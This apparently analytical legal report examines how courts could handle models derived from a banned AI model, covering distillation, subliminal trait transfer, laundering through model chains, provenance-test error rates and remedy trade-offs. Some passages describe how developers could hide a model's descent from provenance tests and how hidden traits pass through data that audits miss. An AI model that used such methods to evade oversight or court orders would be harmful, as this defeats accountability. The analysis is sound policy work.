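Suppose that after "The capital of France is", the teacher assigns "Paris" a probability of 90% and "Lyon" 10%, while the student assigns them 60% and 40%. That position contributes 0.9 · log(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 · log(0.1/0.4), or about 0.23. If the student moves to 80% and 20%, the contribution drops to about 0.04.

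Someone who has only the teacher's written answers can use a simpler loss, −(1/N) Σₙ log p_S(yₙ | n), where yₙ is the token the teacher wrote. Minimizing this loss trains the student to assign high probability to the teacher's text. Defendants have an advantage over outsiders because they can read all the probabilities of a model they own.

#### How much ability the student keeps

How much a model gains from training on another model's output varies a great deal with the task. In *The Distillation Game* (2026), researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small open-weight model, on reasoning written by commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Its score on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, rose from under 1% to 52–55%. On the harder MATH test, its score rose from 1% to 12–16%, but it reached 11% when trained only on questions and correct answers, so the commercial models' reasoning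 added one to five percentage points.

A student may also copy the easiest features of its teacher best. *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026) measures how far distillation moved a summarising model with fewer than a billion parameters from its starting score towards its teacher's. The student closed 92% of the gap on the length of its summaries but only 12% on their faithfulness to the source. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) reports several reasoning tasks on which at least one student did worse than before distillation.

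So distilling a banned model into a small one would often be a poor way to keep its value. A defendant with money could train a much larger student model and would presumably keep more of that value, but it would lose some of the savings that make distillation attractive.

Ability can also be passed from one model to another without any training. In *D-Skill*, Yuan, Li and Gonzalez (2026) compared how a strong model and a weaker one handled the same tasks and wrote the lessons into a document. They then gave the document to the weaker model to read as it worked. This closed 75% to 95% of the performance gap between the two models on spreadsheet tasks, chess puzzles and a simulated household. When both models came from the same family, the weaker one cost 5.7 to 8.3 times less to run per task.

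The weaker model is not a derivative model, because nobody changed its weights, merged it or trained it on another model's outputs. Even an order against a whole model family would not cover it. The tasks were narrow, and a written guide could hardly convey everything a general model can do, but it could convey the part that one product depends on.

### Traits that pass on unseen

In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that student models can pick up traits their training data never mentions, which they called subliminal learning. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a typical experiment. Researchers tell a teacher model to love cats, ask it to continue lists of numbers, and fine-tune a student model on the numbers alone. When asked about animals, the student may show the same fondness for cats.

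How often a student model shows its teacher's trait depends heavily on the training method. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained students on 25,800 number sequences from a cat-loving teacher. A student whose weights could all change freely named the cat as its favourite animal 3% of the time. A student trained with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which uses less computation and restricts the changes to a few directions, did so 87% of the time.

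An earlier paper, *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), concluded that the effect was a by-product of that method. Feng and colleagues dispute this, because full fine-tuning also passed on the trait when they used far more data. Tang and colleagues also produced the effect with full fine-tuning in a small model. The effect therefore seems real, but a court couldn't assume that it had occurred in any particular student model.

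Trait transfer through numbers is much stronger between related models. Tang and colleagues counted the students that preferred the target animal more than any student in a comparison group trained on numbers from an unbiased model. When teacher and student started from the same Pythia model, 97% of students met this test, and their preference typically rose by 35 percentage points. When the two models had different starting weights and had seen their training data in a different order, 19% met it, with a typical rise of 0.8 points. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested whether numbers could pass traits between two unrelated families, OLMo and Qwen, and found no transfer in either direction.

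A defendant who distils a banned model into a sibling is therefore more likely to pass on its hidden defects than one who distils it into an unrelated model. Inspecting the training data may not protect good-faith builders. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, warn that standard auditing of the data would not catch the signal, so a builder could check every line of a dataset and still inherit something from the model that wrote it.

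Most of this evidence concerns harmless preferences, such as a favourite animal. It doesn't establish that a memorised song or a dangerous skill would pass from one model to another through a list of numbers.

### Chains of models and "copyright laundering"

A developer can train a second model on the first one's outputs and a third on the second's. *Copyright Laundering Through the AI Ouroboros* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) names this arrangement after the mythical snake that eats its own tail. It defines copyright laundering as using such chains to erase the trail from a finished model back to the works copied at the start.

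In their account, a developer trains a first model on novels without permission. The developer filters out any of that model's outputs that are too close to the originals, then trains a second model on the rest. An author who sues over copying normally has to show that the defendant had access to her book and that the result is substantially similar to it. If the developer repeats the process, by the third or fourth model there may be no similar passage to show a judge. The author may also be unable to prove that her book influenced the model, since only the developer knows what it trained on.

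Models in a chain can deteriorate if each is trained naively on only its predecessors' outputs, which researchers call model collapse. Mukherjee and Chang accept this but argue that developers can avoid it by using feedback from people or other models to guide the training. They cite methods for training on machine-written data but no documented case of a developer laundering a model this way. The practice is therefore plausible, but its extent is unknown.

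To decide which later models an infringement affects, they ask whether a model is "principally derived" from the first. A model qualifies if its developer started from the first model's weights, distilled it, merged it or relied on its outputs for a material part of the training data. This is narrower than the FTC's "in part" wording, under which a trace is enough. (Mukherjee and Chang would have courts presume that such models are tainted unless their developers prove otherwise.)

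The test for derivation does not require intent to hide anything, although the word "laundering" suggests it and the definition of laundering refers to erasing the trail systematically. A start-up that fine-tunes on a public dataset, unaware that an infringing model wrote most of it, has a principally derived model, and so does a developer who planned the whole chain. The test can therefore identify models that might be laundered, but it cannot distinguish developers who meant to launder a model from those who did so unknowingly.

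### How often tests for descent go wrong

A court could ask an expert to test whether a suspect model descends from the banned one. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* describes such a test for fine-tuned models and applies it to more than 600 models. The test compares the suspect's answers with those of the alleged parent and of several unrelated models. It reports descent only if the suspect resembles the parent significantly more than it resembles any of the others.

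Detecting distillation is harder. Rawat and colleagues measure how much more probability the suspect model assigns to the alleged teacher's answers than an earlier version of the suspect did. They tested this on 19 student models they had trained themselves, so they knew each one's teacher.

| Suspect model | Conditions of the test | Real descendants missed | False accusations |
|---|---|---|---|
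| Fine-tuned or similar | Several possible parents | 10–20% | 5–10% of all accusations |
| Fine-tuned or similar | One parent suspected from the start | About the same | Close to none |
| Distilled | Experts had calibrated the test on the same teachers | 6 of 19 | 0 of 19 |
| Distilled | The teacher was new to the test | 6 of 19 | 5 of 19 |

A court would usually know which model it had banned, so the second row is the relevant one for fine-tuned models. False accusations arise mainly when two developers have independently trained on similar data or for the same specialised job, such as medical diagnosis. Even a low error rate could produce many false accusations if someone searched an entire website. A test that erred once in a thousand times would wrongly flag nearly 1,900 of the 1.86 million Hugging Face models that Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg studied.

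The study probably underestimates how many models the test misses, because it assumed that nobody was trying to hide which model another was built from. The test is most reliable for honest builders, whom the court has the least reason to look for.

Experts who can inspect a model's internals may do better. *SELF* (2025) recognised heavily fine-tuned versions of Meta's Llama 2 that older methods had missed, and the fingerprint in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) stayed almost unchanged across every fine-tuned model its developers tried. Both papers also cover merged models. Before relying on a high similarity score, a judge would still need to know how often unrelated models score as high.

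Whether a distilled model can be detected depends largely on its teacher. Rawat and colleagues detected all twelve students of two teachers that write out their reasoning, but only one of seven students of Llama 3.3 70B, which doesn't. They also tested seven publicly available models that other developers had distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and detected six with no false accusations. When they had only R1's final answers and not its written reasoning, they could no longer identify it as the teacher of any of these models. Many commercial developers show customers only the answers or a summary of the reasoning, so an outside expert may also lack the full reasoning.

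The zero in the table's third row also doesn't rule out a false detection rate so high that few judges would close a business based on the test. *Steal the Knowledge, Inherit the Mark* (2026), which tests another detection method, points out that zero false detections in ten models is compatible with a true rate of almost 26%. By the same arithmetic, zero in nineteen is compatible with about 15%, since a test with that rate would still have roughly a one in twenty chance of clearing nineteen innocent models in a row.

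Better guarantees are possible if the teacher's developer prepares in advance. *Watermark Basins* (2026) describes a hidden statistical mark in a teacher's outputs that shows up in its students. An expert can set the acceptable rate of false accusations before testing. In trials on models that had not learned from the teacher, the actual rate matched the rate set. The method suits a developer who fears that rivals will copy its model, but it would do little against a defendant who intends to launder its own, because that defendant has no reason to mark the outputs.

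#### The accusation against Upstage

One such dispute, in South Korea, began with a false accusation. On January 1, 2026, Ko Seokhyun, the head of PsionicAI, claimed on LinkedIn that a rival company, Upstage, had derived its Solar Open 100B model from GLM-4.5-Air, by the Chinese developer Zhipu AI. He had compared one type of parameter in the two models and found 96.8% similarity in places. Upstage was competing in a government programme that required companies to build their models from scratch, so it could have lost its place because of the claim.

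According to The Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*, Upstage held a public session the next day, broadcast it live and disclosed the model's entire training record. Its chief executive explained that these parameters are similar in almost any large language model. Ko apologised on January 3.

Upstage cleared its name in two days because it had complete records and was willing to show them. A small builder who had kept no records could have been just as innocent but unable to prove it. Mukherjee and Chang would let courts treat technical tests as "corroborative, not dispositive" and read them alongside documents about a model's history, an approach that the tests' error rates support.

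### The February 2026 accusations

On February 23, 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of distilling its Claude models through more than 16 million exchanges, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes over 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, and it said the developers used resellers who spread the traffic over large networks of accounts.

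Anthropic linked the accounts to the developers through network addresses, signs in the computing infrastructure and details of the requests. Some of those details matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Anthropic said that, in some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. The announcement describes this evidence but doesn't include the underlying logs. The evidence is fairly specific about who used the accounts, but much weaker on how far Claude's answers improved the developers' models.

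Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* judged distillation's likely impact "very mixed". Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, makes a similar point about DeepSeek, which had by far the fewest exchanges with Claude but makes some of China's most powerful models. An order against every model trained on Claude's outputs would treat one that gained very little from them the same as one that gained a great deal.

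Anthropic calls distillation "a widely used and legitimate training method" and says that leading laboratories routinely distil their own models into cheaper versions. Some laboratories also distil each other's models. Sokhansanj recalls that Elon Musk, testifying in his lawsuit against OpenAI's Sam Altman, acknowledged that his company xAI had distilled OpenAI models to some extent and said that AI companies generally do this. Lichtenberg (2026), reporting the accusations in *Fortune*, placed them in a long debate about where fraud ends and standard industry practice begins. The dispute over Kimi K3 reopened that debate in July.

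Anthropic also warned that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep the safeguards that stop a model from helping with, say, biological weapons. If so, a derivative could be more dangerous than the banned original. The announcement includes no measurements, and Sokhansanj wants the US government to test whether distillation transfers dangerous abilities or removes safeguards.

### Whether learning from outputs is unlawful

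Sokhansanj doubts that distillation by itself breaks US law. Copyright can protect a model's software code, but distillation doesn't copy that code, and answers that no human wrote have no author under copyright law. Patent law fits poorly because a developer can imitate a model's answers without using a patented method.

Trade secret law comes a little closer to covering distillation. In *Compulife v. Newman*, a federal appeals court let a claim go ahead against a company that had scraped insurance quotes in bulk from a public website. But that case involved a proprietary database and allegations of copied code, whereas a distiller ordinarily gets the same kind of answers as any paying customer, but many more of them.

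How the distiller gained access may matter more. Breaking a developer's terms of service can be a breach of contract. But since the Supreme Court's 2021 decision in *Van Buren v. United States*, it is generally not enough for liability under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law. Evading a block with false accounts or someone else's credentials might be enough. On the facts Anthropic alleges, the fraudulent accounts are therefore a better basis for a case than the training.

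None of these laws would do much to stop a defendant from distilling its own banned model, because the defendant needs no false accounts, can't steal its own trade secrets and has no terms of service with itself. The order itself has to prohibit it. An order not to "use" the model arguably covers distillation, because generating answers to train a student model is a use. It is less clear whether that wording covers a student model trained after the order on answers the defendant saved before it.

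The doubts about distillation also concern only the teacher's developer. If a teacher reproduces song lyrics and a student memorises them, the songwriter has the same copyright even though a machine supplied the copy. Under the Munich court's reasoning, the student's weights could themselves infringe that copyright.

### Telling a launderer from a customer

Suppose a firm distils a language model in January to get a cheaper assistant for its help desk. In June a court orders the model's developer to stop using the model. In July the developer distils the same model with the same software, gives the resulting student model a new name and moves its old customers to it. The two students might be almost identical, and a test for descent would give the same result for both. Only the developer has laundered the model, and the court can establish this only by asking who controls each student, what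 they knew and why they made it.

Control should include more than formal ownership. If the developer's founders set up a new company with the same staff and customers, a court has good reason to treat the new company's model as the developer's own. It has less reason to do so when an unconnected firm downloaded the weights before the lawsuit, even if that firm's model is closer to the original.

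Knowledge matters because nobody can set out to escape an order, or a lawsuit likely to lead to one, without knowing about it. But knowledge isn't enough to make someone a launderer. If the help-desk firm reads about the order in June and simply keeps its assistant running, it hasn't laundered anything. Whether it should be allowed to continue is a separate question.

Purpose is the hardest to prove, especially since developers often distil their own models for ordinary reasons. The developer in the example might say it had always planned a smaller version for July. Budgets and engineering plans from before the lawsuit would support that story, while a rushed project that began the week after the judgment would undermine it. It would also count against the developer if the student replaced the banned model without being cheaper or better.

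Mukherjee and Chang think intent is practically impossible to reconstruct across a long chain of models, where many people and automated systems each make a small contribution. That is a fair objection to asking about the state of mind of every developer down to the tenth generation. But a laundering inquiry can be limited to the purpose of the defendant and anyone working with it. The court can order the defendant to produce its training records, internal messages and agreements with whoever received the weights. If the defendant failed to preserve those records once it could foresee the lawsuit, US procedural rules allow sanctions, and in some cases the judge may infer that the missing records would have hurt its case.

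## The arguments for broad and for narrow orders

Courts will sometimes be wrong about who made a derivative model and why, even after a careful inquiry, so a broad order will stop some honest businesses and a narrow one will leave some laundered models running. Legal scholars disagree about which mistake courts should risk, partly because they disagree about who can realistically prove where a model came from.

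### How far a wrong should taint later work

American criminal courts generally exclude evidence that the police found through an illegal search. They also exclude later evidence that the police would not have found without that search, which lawyers call the fruit of the poisonous tree. If officers illegally search a flat and find the address of a warehouse, the court may exclude whatever they then find in the warehouse.

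Lemley (2017), in *The Fruit of the Poisonous Tree in IP Law*, considered whether intellectual property law should reach products that don't infringe but were developed through infringement. Suppose a laboratory uses a patented microscope without permission and discovers a new drug. The drug doesn't infringe the microscope patent, but the laboratory might never have found it without infringing. A student model distilled from an infringing teacher raises the same problem if the student contains none of the copied works.

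US law deals with such products inconsistently, and trade secret law is the harshest. In *Smith v. Dravo* (1953), a company learned another firm's secrets while negotiating to buy it, then entered the same business itself. It used the firm's confidential patent applications to redesign its product to avoid infringement. The court held it liable partly for this, because the secrets had given it a commercial advantage. By the same reasoning, a developer that stole a rival's records of failed experiments could be liable for a model that contains nothing of the rival's, because it had learned from the records what not to try.

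Copyright courts usually look at the finished product, so they refuse to stop its sale if its maker copied a work at an intermediate stage but none of that work remains. If even a little remains, an injunction can be very broad. One court halted the film *12 Monkeys* mid-release because a single scene showed a chair to which the plaintiff held the copyright. Patent courts take a position in between. They would not ban the drug in the microscope example, but they might award the patent owner a royalty on it.

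Lemley doubts that anyone chose these differences deliberately, and he proposes one set of considerations for all of them. A court should look at how much the defendant added, because banning a more valuable product does more damage. It should also ask whether the defendant infringed knowingly, because the threat of a heavier remedy can push a deliberate infringer to ask for a licence, but not someone who doesn't know there is anything to license. The chance of detection may also matter. If most infringements of a certain kind stay hidden, the penalty for the rest has to be larger to deter anyone.

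He is more wary of a related argument, that owners deserve a share of the defendant's later products when the infringement itself brought in too little money to compensate them. He thinks this argument is easy to abuse, because there is no obviously right amount for an owner to recover, and a small return may only mean that most of the value came from the defendant.

The resulting rule is fairly narrow. Outside trade secret law, an owner should have rights over a non-infringing product only if the infringement was wilful and there is reason to think it would otherwise go undetected or unremedied. Even then, if the defendant made a substantial contribution of its own, a court should let the owner claim payment for what its work contributed but not stop the sale of the new product.

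This rule works well for clear cases of model laundering. A developer that distils its own banned model in the month after the judgment knows about the order, can easily hide the copying and adds almost nothing of its own. A firm that distilled the same model for its help desk six months earlier did not know of any wrongdoing and may have added a good deal of its own work.

The rule is less clear about whose knowledge counts. In Lemley's examples, the person who infringes usually also makes the new product. In a model family, they are often different people. A developer may deliberately train a model on pirated books, and an innocent builder may then fine-tune it. Lemley's reason for considering knowledge suggests that a court should consider what the builder knew when deciding what happens to the builder's model, because the threat of losing it can't deter someone who doesn't know of any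 wrong.

A builder who acted in good faith would still be liable if its own weights contained an infringing copy. In *Lipton v. Nature Co.* (1995), a case that Lemley cites, a company had paid the wrong person for a licence to print a list on T-shirts, and the court held it liable anyway. A builder who relies on a permissive licence from an uploader with no right to grant it is in much the same position.

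### Presuming that descendants are tainted

Mukherjee and Chang would keep Lemley's test for simpler cases but think it fails for long chains of models. They point out that intent is hard to reconstruct and that infringement becomes harder to detect with every generation of models. A court also can't measure what one unlawfully copied input contributed to a general-purpose model, let alone what that model contributed to its successors.

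Lemley thinks a low chance of detection can justify a broader remedy, so their point about detection doesn't really count against him. His test would lead towards the result they want. Their point about contribution is stronger. If a third-generation model writes good thrillers, no expert can say with confidence how much of that skill came from a particular set of pirated novels.

They therefore propose that courts presume a later model is tainted if the plaintiff shows that it is "principally derived" from the original, as any fine-tuned, merged or distilled version would be. The presumption applies only after a court has found that the original model's developer infringed copyright in training it, and that fair use, the US doctrine that permits some unlicensed copying, does not excuse the infringement.

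The later model's developer can rebut the presumption in two ways. It can produce records that show an independent and lawful origin, such as lists of its training data, licences and a history of saved versions. Or it can prove that it has removed the taint, by retraining the model from scratch on lawful data or by unlearning (removing the influence of particular data from a trained model). Filtering the most obvious copies out of the original model's outputs would not be enough.

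Mukherjee and Chang put this burden on developers because developers hold the evidence. US patent law has a similar rule for manufacturing processes, which also take place out of sight. Once a patent owner makes a preliminary showing that a manufacturer used the patented process, the manufacturer must prove that it used a different one.

#### Whether a good-faith builder could rebut it

The reason for shifting the burden applies to a company that planned and ran a whole chain of models. It applies much less to a builder who downloaded an open-weight model and fine-tuned it, because the builder doesn't have the original developer's training records.

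Neither way of rebutting the presumption would help this builder much. It can't show an independent origin, since it openly started from the condemned model. It can't afford to retrain a large model from scratch. To use unlearning, it would have to know which data to remove and then prove to a court that the removal had worked. In practice, then, the presumption would be close to conclusive against an honest fine-tuner. A builder would have a better chance if it had trained its own model on a mixed dataset without knowing that the data included some of the condemned model's outputs.

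A procedural rule gives builders some protection. Mukherjee and Chang point out that a developer that has lost on whether its training was unlawful may be unable to reopen the question when a new plaintiff sues. But the rule binds only that developer and those with a close legal connection to it. An independent builder would presumably be free to argue that the original training was lawful. It would then have to pay to defend the developer's choice of training data, without having the developer's documents.

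Their leading example of a model that would trigger the presumption comes from *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence*. ROSS had trained a legal research tool on summaries from Westlaw, a competing service, and a federal court in Delaware ruled in 2025 that this was not fair use. The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, agreed in September 2026 but distinguished the tool from generative AI (The Rio Times, *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*, 2026). The case shows that a court can find training unlawful, but it is a poor guide to chains of models, because a tool that finds passages in existing judgments gives other developers little new text to train a successor on.

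#### The effect on innovation

Critics could say the presumption would frighten developers away from useful work. Mukherjee and Chang answer that it requires a prior court ruling, and that record-keeping costs should fall as standard tools appear. They also think clear rules, even strict ones, might deter small firms less than the present uncertainty does. As a comparison, they cite the growth of licensed music streaming after the file-sharing service Napster closed.

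The comparison with Napster is less encouraging for builders than for copyright owners. A listener who lost Napster could eventually hear the same songs on a licensed service, but a builder who loses a base model has to repeat its training and testing on a different one. Napster was also the defendant, so a good-faith builder would be more like an innocent company that had built a product on top of Napster.

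Mukherjee and Chang disagree with Lemley most deeply about what a builder adds. Lemley would let a valuable new product stay on sale even if its maker infringed along the way. Mukherjee and Chang acknowledge that, under their rule, a model's useful new purpose could not excuse an infringement earlier in the chain. They accept this drawback to close the loophole, since a developer could otherwise excuse any amount of unlawful copying by putting one worthwhile product at the end.

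They partly soften the rule at the remedy stage, where a court could consider the builder's reliance and culpability and would order destruction only in exceptional cases. But this brings back some of the questions they wanted to avoid, because a judge deciding whether a narrower order would be fair would again need to know roughly how much the unlawful material contributed and how much the builder added. The presumption determines who must produce that evidence, but it doesn't make the model's value easier to divide.

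### Keeping an order in proportion to the wrong

The FTC officials who promoted deletion orders relied heavily on deterrence. In an article cited by Wilf-Townsend, Rohit Chopra, the commissioner who dissented in the YouTube case, wrote that repeat offending had become a calculated cost of doing business. His colleague Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, quoted in Lawfare, wanted enforcement to "send a clear message" to companies that collect data illegally to train models. A company can budget for a fine, but losing its main product would be much harder to absorb.

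Deterrence is a better argument for taking a model from the company that broke the law than for taking derivative models from the builders who adapted it. A developer that gives its weights away usually owes builders nothing if the weights become unusable, so their losses would cost it little. The threat of losing derivative models might still deter developers indirectly if builders avoided those with doubtful training data, but builders often can't tell which developers those are.

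Wilf-Townsend accepts that deletion can deter misconduct and prevent continuing harm, but he objects that the "no bad bytes" rule applies regardless of scale. Suppose a company trained a model on a trillion words, and a million of them (0.0001 percent) came from a website whose owner had forbidden copying. If the copying was illegal, the rule would require the company to delete the model, even if leaving those words out would have made no noticeable difference to it.

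Private plaintiffs have no reason to be as selective about their cases as the FTC has been so far. A person with a claim worth $5,000 could threaten a model that cost $78 million to train, and the developer might pay far more than $5,000 to remove even a small risk of losing it. If the order could also cover derivative models, the plaintiff would have more bargaining power, because the developer's customers would press it to settle.

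#### What disgorgement requires

The Supreme Court's decision in *Sripetch v. SEC* helps to test Wilf-Townsend's claim that these orders are not really disgorgement. On June 4, 2026, the Court held that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, can obtain disgorgement without proving that investors lost money. McDermott's *Narrow Supreme Court ruling allows SEC to obtain disgorgement* describes the decision as unanimous but narrow. At first sight, the decision makes deletion easier to defend, because people whose data a company misused often can't show a financial loss either.

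But the Court measured disgorgement by the wrongdoer's gain, which supports Wilf-Townsend. One of the older cases it relied on, *Edwards v. Lee's Administrator*, concerned a Kentucky man who ran tours of a cave partly under his neighbour's land. The neighbour had no entrance and so could not have run tours himself. He still received a share of the profits based on how much of the cave was under his land, whereas a "no bad bytes" rule would have closed the whole cave.

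#### What a court would weigh instead

Wilf-Townsend wants courts to consider the defendant's knowledge and culpability, balance the hardships and ask whether a more tailored remedy would be enough. He draws these factors from older doctrines that have also dealt with innocent improvers. The hardships he wants balanced include harm to third parties, which would help good-faith builders, whose losses count under the *eBay* test only as part of the public interest, if at all.

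Wilf-Townsend's test also involves estimating how much of a model's value came from unlawful data. Margot Kaminski, reviewing his article in Jotwell, objects that this could undo one of the main advantages of deletion. Regulators turned to deletion partly because nobody could reliably price a privacy violation, and under this test they might have to price part of a model instead.

Derivative models make the valuation harder. Suppose unlawful data accounts for 5% of the value of an original model, and the original accounts for 40% of the value of a product built on it. Multiplying the two attributes 2% of the product's value to the unlawful data. But both inputs would be guesses, and the multiplication assumes that the data matters equally to every use of the model. A small set of medical records might add very little to the value of a general chatbot but account for almost all the value of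 a version that a hospital uses.

Kaminski's objection is less damaging if a court needs only a rough answer. Unlawful data clearly matters to a face recognition system trained entirely on misused photographs, and it almost certainly doesn't matter to a general language model if it comes from one website and makes up a tiny fraction of the training data. A judge can usually tell these cases apart. In the harder cases between them, it may be safer to rely on culpability and hardship than on an expert's percentage.

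### Who bears the loss

Christina Lee's *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement*, an article for the *UC Irvine Law Review*, raises a different problem, which is that a deletion order can be proportionate in total and still fall on the wrong people. Lee argues that several companies may contribute to one AI product, so the wrongdoer and whoever loses the model may be at different points in the supply chain. According to Kaminski's review in Jotwell, Lee concludes that deletion often has little impact on the wrongdoer and may disproportionately affect innocent third parties, especially those who use a general-purpose model for their own purposes.

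In the first deletion order, the FTC required Cambridge Analytica to delete its algorithms. The company had filed for bankruptcy more than a year earlier, in 2018, so it had little left to lose. If other firms had built products on those algorithms, a broad order would have hurt them much more than it hurt Cambridge Analytica.

Lee's criticism applies best to open-weight models, because their developers may earn nothing from the copies that other people run. It is weaker for a company like Suno, which runs its own service. An order to switch off Suno's models would hurt its customers, but it would also take away the main source of income of the company it targets.

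Declining to act for the sake of innocent users may also invite abuse. A developer that expected to lose a lawsuit could publish its weights a month before the judgment and encourage as many businesses as possible to adopt them. If the court then refused to disturb those businesses, the developer would have used them to protect itself. Limiting protection to builders who acted before they had notice of the claim would weaken this tactic, but it would not stop a developer that published the weights before anyone sued.

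Lee accepts that a broad order that burdens innocent people may be right if the offence is egregious or the potential harm great, but thinks that in many instances neither will be true. Unlike an order to surrender wrongful gains, a recall is justified by a pattern of hazardous defects, whether or not anyone behaved wrongly. Regulators also have milder options than a full recall, such as warnings and repairs. In *Scaling Laws*, a *Lawfare* podcast, Frazier and Lee (2026) also discuss alternatives such as injunctions, further fine-tuning and unlearning.

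Her distinction explains why the same builder might deserve different treatment in two cases. If a developer trained a harmless translation model on stolen documents, a builder's copy hurts no one else, and a court can try to collect the unlawful gains from the developer alone. If the model helps people make weapons, the court has to care about every copy, including those held by innocent builders.

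### Comparing the costs of mistakes

The choice between broad and narrow orders depends on how many derivative models are laundered, how much harm they do and how much honest builders would lose. A simple calculation, made for this report with assumed numbers, shows how these factors interact.

Let q be the share of derivative models that are laundered, R the loss to each honest builder whom an order stops, and H the harm from each laundered model that stays in use. An order can reach only a share e of the laundered models, because some owners will hide theirs or move them abroad.

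A court could also examine each derivative model before stopping it. Call this a screened order. The screening wrongly flags a share f of honest models and misses a share m of laundered ones. The average cost per derivative model is then:

- Narrow order: qH
- Broad order: (1 − q)R + q(1 − e)H
- Screened order: (1 − q)fR + q(1 − e(1 − m))H

The narrow order leaves every laundered model running, while the broad order stops every honest builder and every laundered model it can reach. The screened order stops the honest builders that the screening flags by mistake, and it stops only the laundered models that the screening catches and the order can reach.

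Suppose that 20 of 1,000 derivative models are laundered and the other 980 were built in good faith. Each good-faith builder would lose $1 million. The screening wrongly flags 5% of the good-faith models and misses 20% of the laundered ones.

| Harm per laundered model (H) | Laundered models within reach (e) | Narrow order | Broad order | Screened order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 100% | $200 million | $980 million | $89 million |
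| $1 billion | 100% | $20 billion | $0.98 billion | $4.05 billion |
| $1 billion | 10% | $20 billion | $18.98 billion | $18.45 billion |

If each laundered model does $10 million of harm, as might happen in a large commercial dispute, the broad order is by far the worst choice. It closes 980 honest businesses to stop 20 laundered models that together do $200 million of harm. Screening costs much less, but it stops 49 honest models along with 16 laundered ones. Three-quarters of the models it stops belong to people who did nothing wrong, because honest models are so much more common.

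If each laundered model does $1 billion of harm, the four that the screening misses do $4 billion. That is more than the cost of stopping every honest builder, so the broad order is better.

If the order can reach only a tenth of the laundered models, the broad order closes all 980 honest businesses but stops only two launderers. Screening is again the cheapest choice, but only by about $500 million, because about $18 billion of harm continues either way. Reaching more copies would matter more than choosing the right breadth. Raising the share within reach from 10% to 20% would save $2 billion under the broad order.

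The formulas also give the levels of harm at which the best choice changes. If every laundered model is within reach, the narrow order is cheapest when each one does less than about $3 million of harm, the broad order is cheapest above about $233 million, and screening is cheapest in between. If only a tenth are within reach, both thresholds are ten times higher, at roughly $31 million and $2.3 billion.

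#### How good the screening would have to be

Published error rates for tests of descent can't simply replace f and m, because those tests don't separate honest builders from launderers. A court that has to judge control, knowledge and purpose could easily be wrong more often than the example assumes.

Suppose the screening test had error rates as high as those Rawat and colleagues found when testing for distillation from an unfamiliar teacher, about 26% for false alarms and 32% for misses. If each laundered model caused $10 million in harm, the screened order would cost about $319 million and the narrow order would be better because it would cost $200 million.

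The inquiry also costs money, which the formulas leave out. In the first row of the table, screening saves $111 million compared with the narrow order, or $111,000 for each of the 1,000 models. A dispute over one model's training records, with lawyers and experts on both sides, could quickly use up that amount. So a court would probably have to limit the inquiry to models with some visible link to the defendant, such as shared staff or a transfer of weights after the lawsuit began.

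#### When the share of laundered models changes

The calculation treats the share of laundered models as fixed, but that share would depend partly on the scope of the order. If courts always confined their orders to the original weights, defendants would learn that they could keep most of a model's value by fine-tuning it for a few days, and more of them would do so.

This could reverse the result in the first row. If broad orders keep the laundered share at 2% while narrow orders let it rise to 10%, then at $10 million of harm per model, the narrow order would cost $1 billion, slightly more than the broad order's $980 million. Nobody knows how strongly defendants would respond, because courts have issued few orders of this kind. A screened order that reliably caught the defendant's own derivatives might deter most laundering without threatening anyone else.

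#### When honest copies are dangerous too

The calculation also assumes that an honest builder's model does no harm. That is reasonable if the wrong lies in how the developer obtained its data and the builder's model doesn't reproduce any of that data. But if the original model can help someone carry out a serious attack, the assumption is unreasonable because a fine-tuned copy may have the same ability. Even if the builder never misuses it, a customer might, or a thief could steal the weights.

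If each honest copy has a 1% chance of causing $1 billion of harm, its expected harm is $10 million, ten times what the builder would lose by giving it up. In the third row of the table, the screened order leaves 931 honest models running, so this expected harm adds $9.31 billion to its cost, for a total of $27.76 billion. The broad order still costs $18.98 billion if honest builders obey it, so it becomes the better choice even though most launderers escape. The builders' good faith might entitle them to time or compensation, but it would not make their copies safer.

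## How older law treats people who built in good faith on another's property

Courts and legislatures have long had to decide what people who innocently build on someone else's property may keep, what they must pay, and whether it matters when they learned of the owner's claim. These disputes have involved timber, land, stolen goods, trade secrets, films and patents. Wilf-Townsend, whose proportionality test also borrows from older doctrine, cites a 2022 article by Emma Elder that proposes the part of this law on "wrongful improvers" as a guide for the FTC's deletion orders.

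### Timber made into hoops

The law of accession decides who owns a thing that one person has made from another's materials. Justice Thomas Cooley wrote the Michigan Supreme Court's 1871 opinion in a leading American case, *Wetherbee v. Green*. George Wetherbee had bought timber from a man named Sumner, cut it and made it into hoops. Before buying, he got a summary of the land's title from local agents that listed Sumner as a co-owner, but Sumner had already sold his share. The owners sued for the hoops, which were worth nearly $700. Wetherbee offered to show that the standing timber had been worth only $25.

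The trial court rejected Wetherbee's evidence and ruled for the owners. Cooley sent the case back for a new trial. If Wetherbee could prove his good faith and the values he claimed, he could keep the hoops, and the owners could claim only damages for the trespass. If the owners had gotten the hoops, an honest man would have lost about 28 times the value of what he took. Cooley thought the law of private injuries should mainly compensate victims, not punish people who meant no harm.

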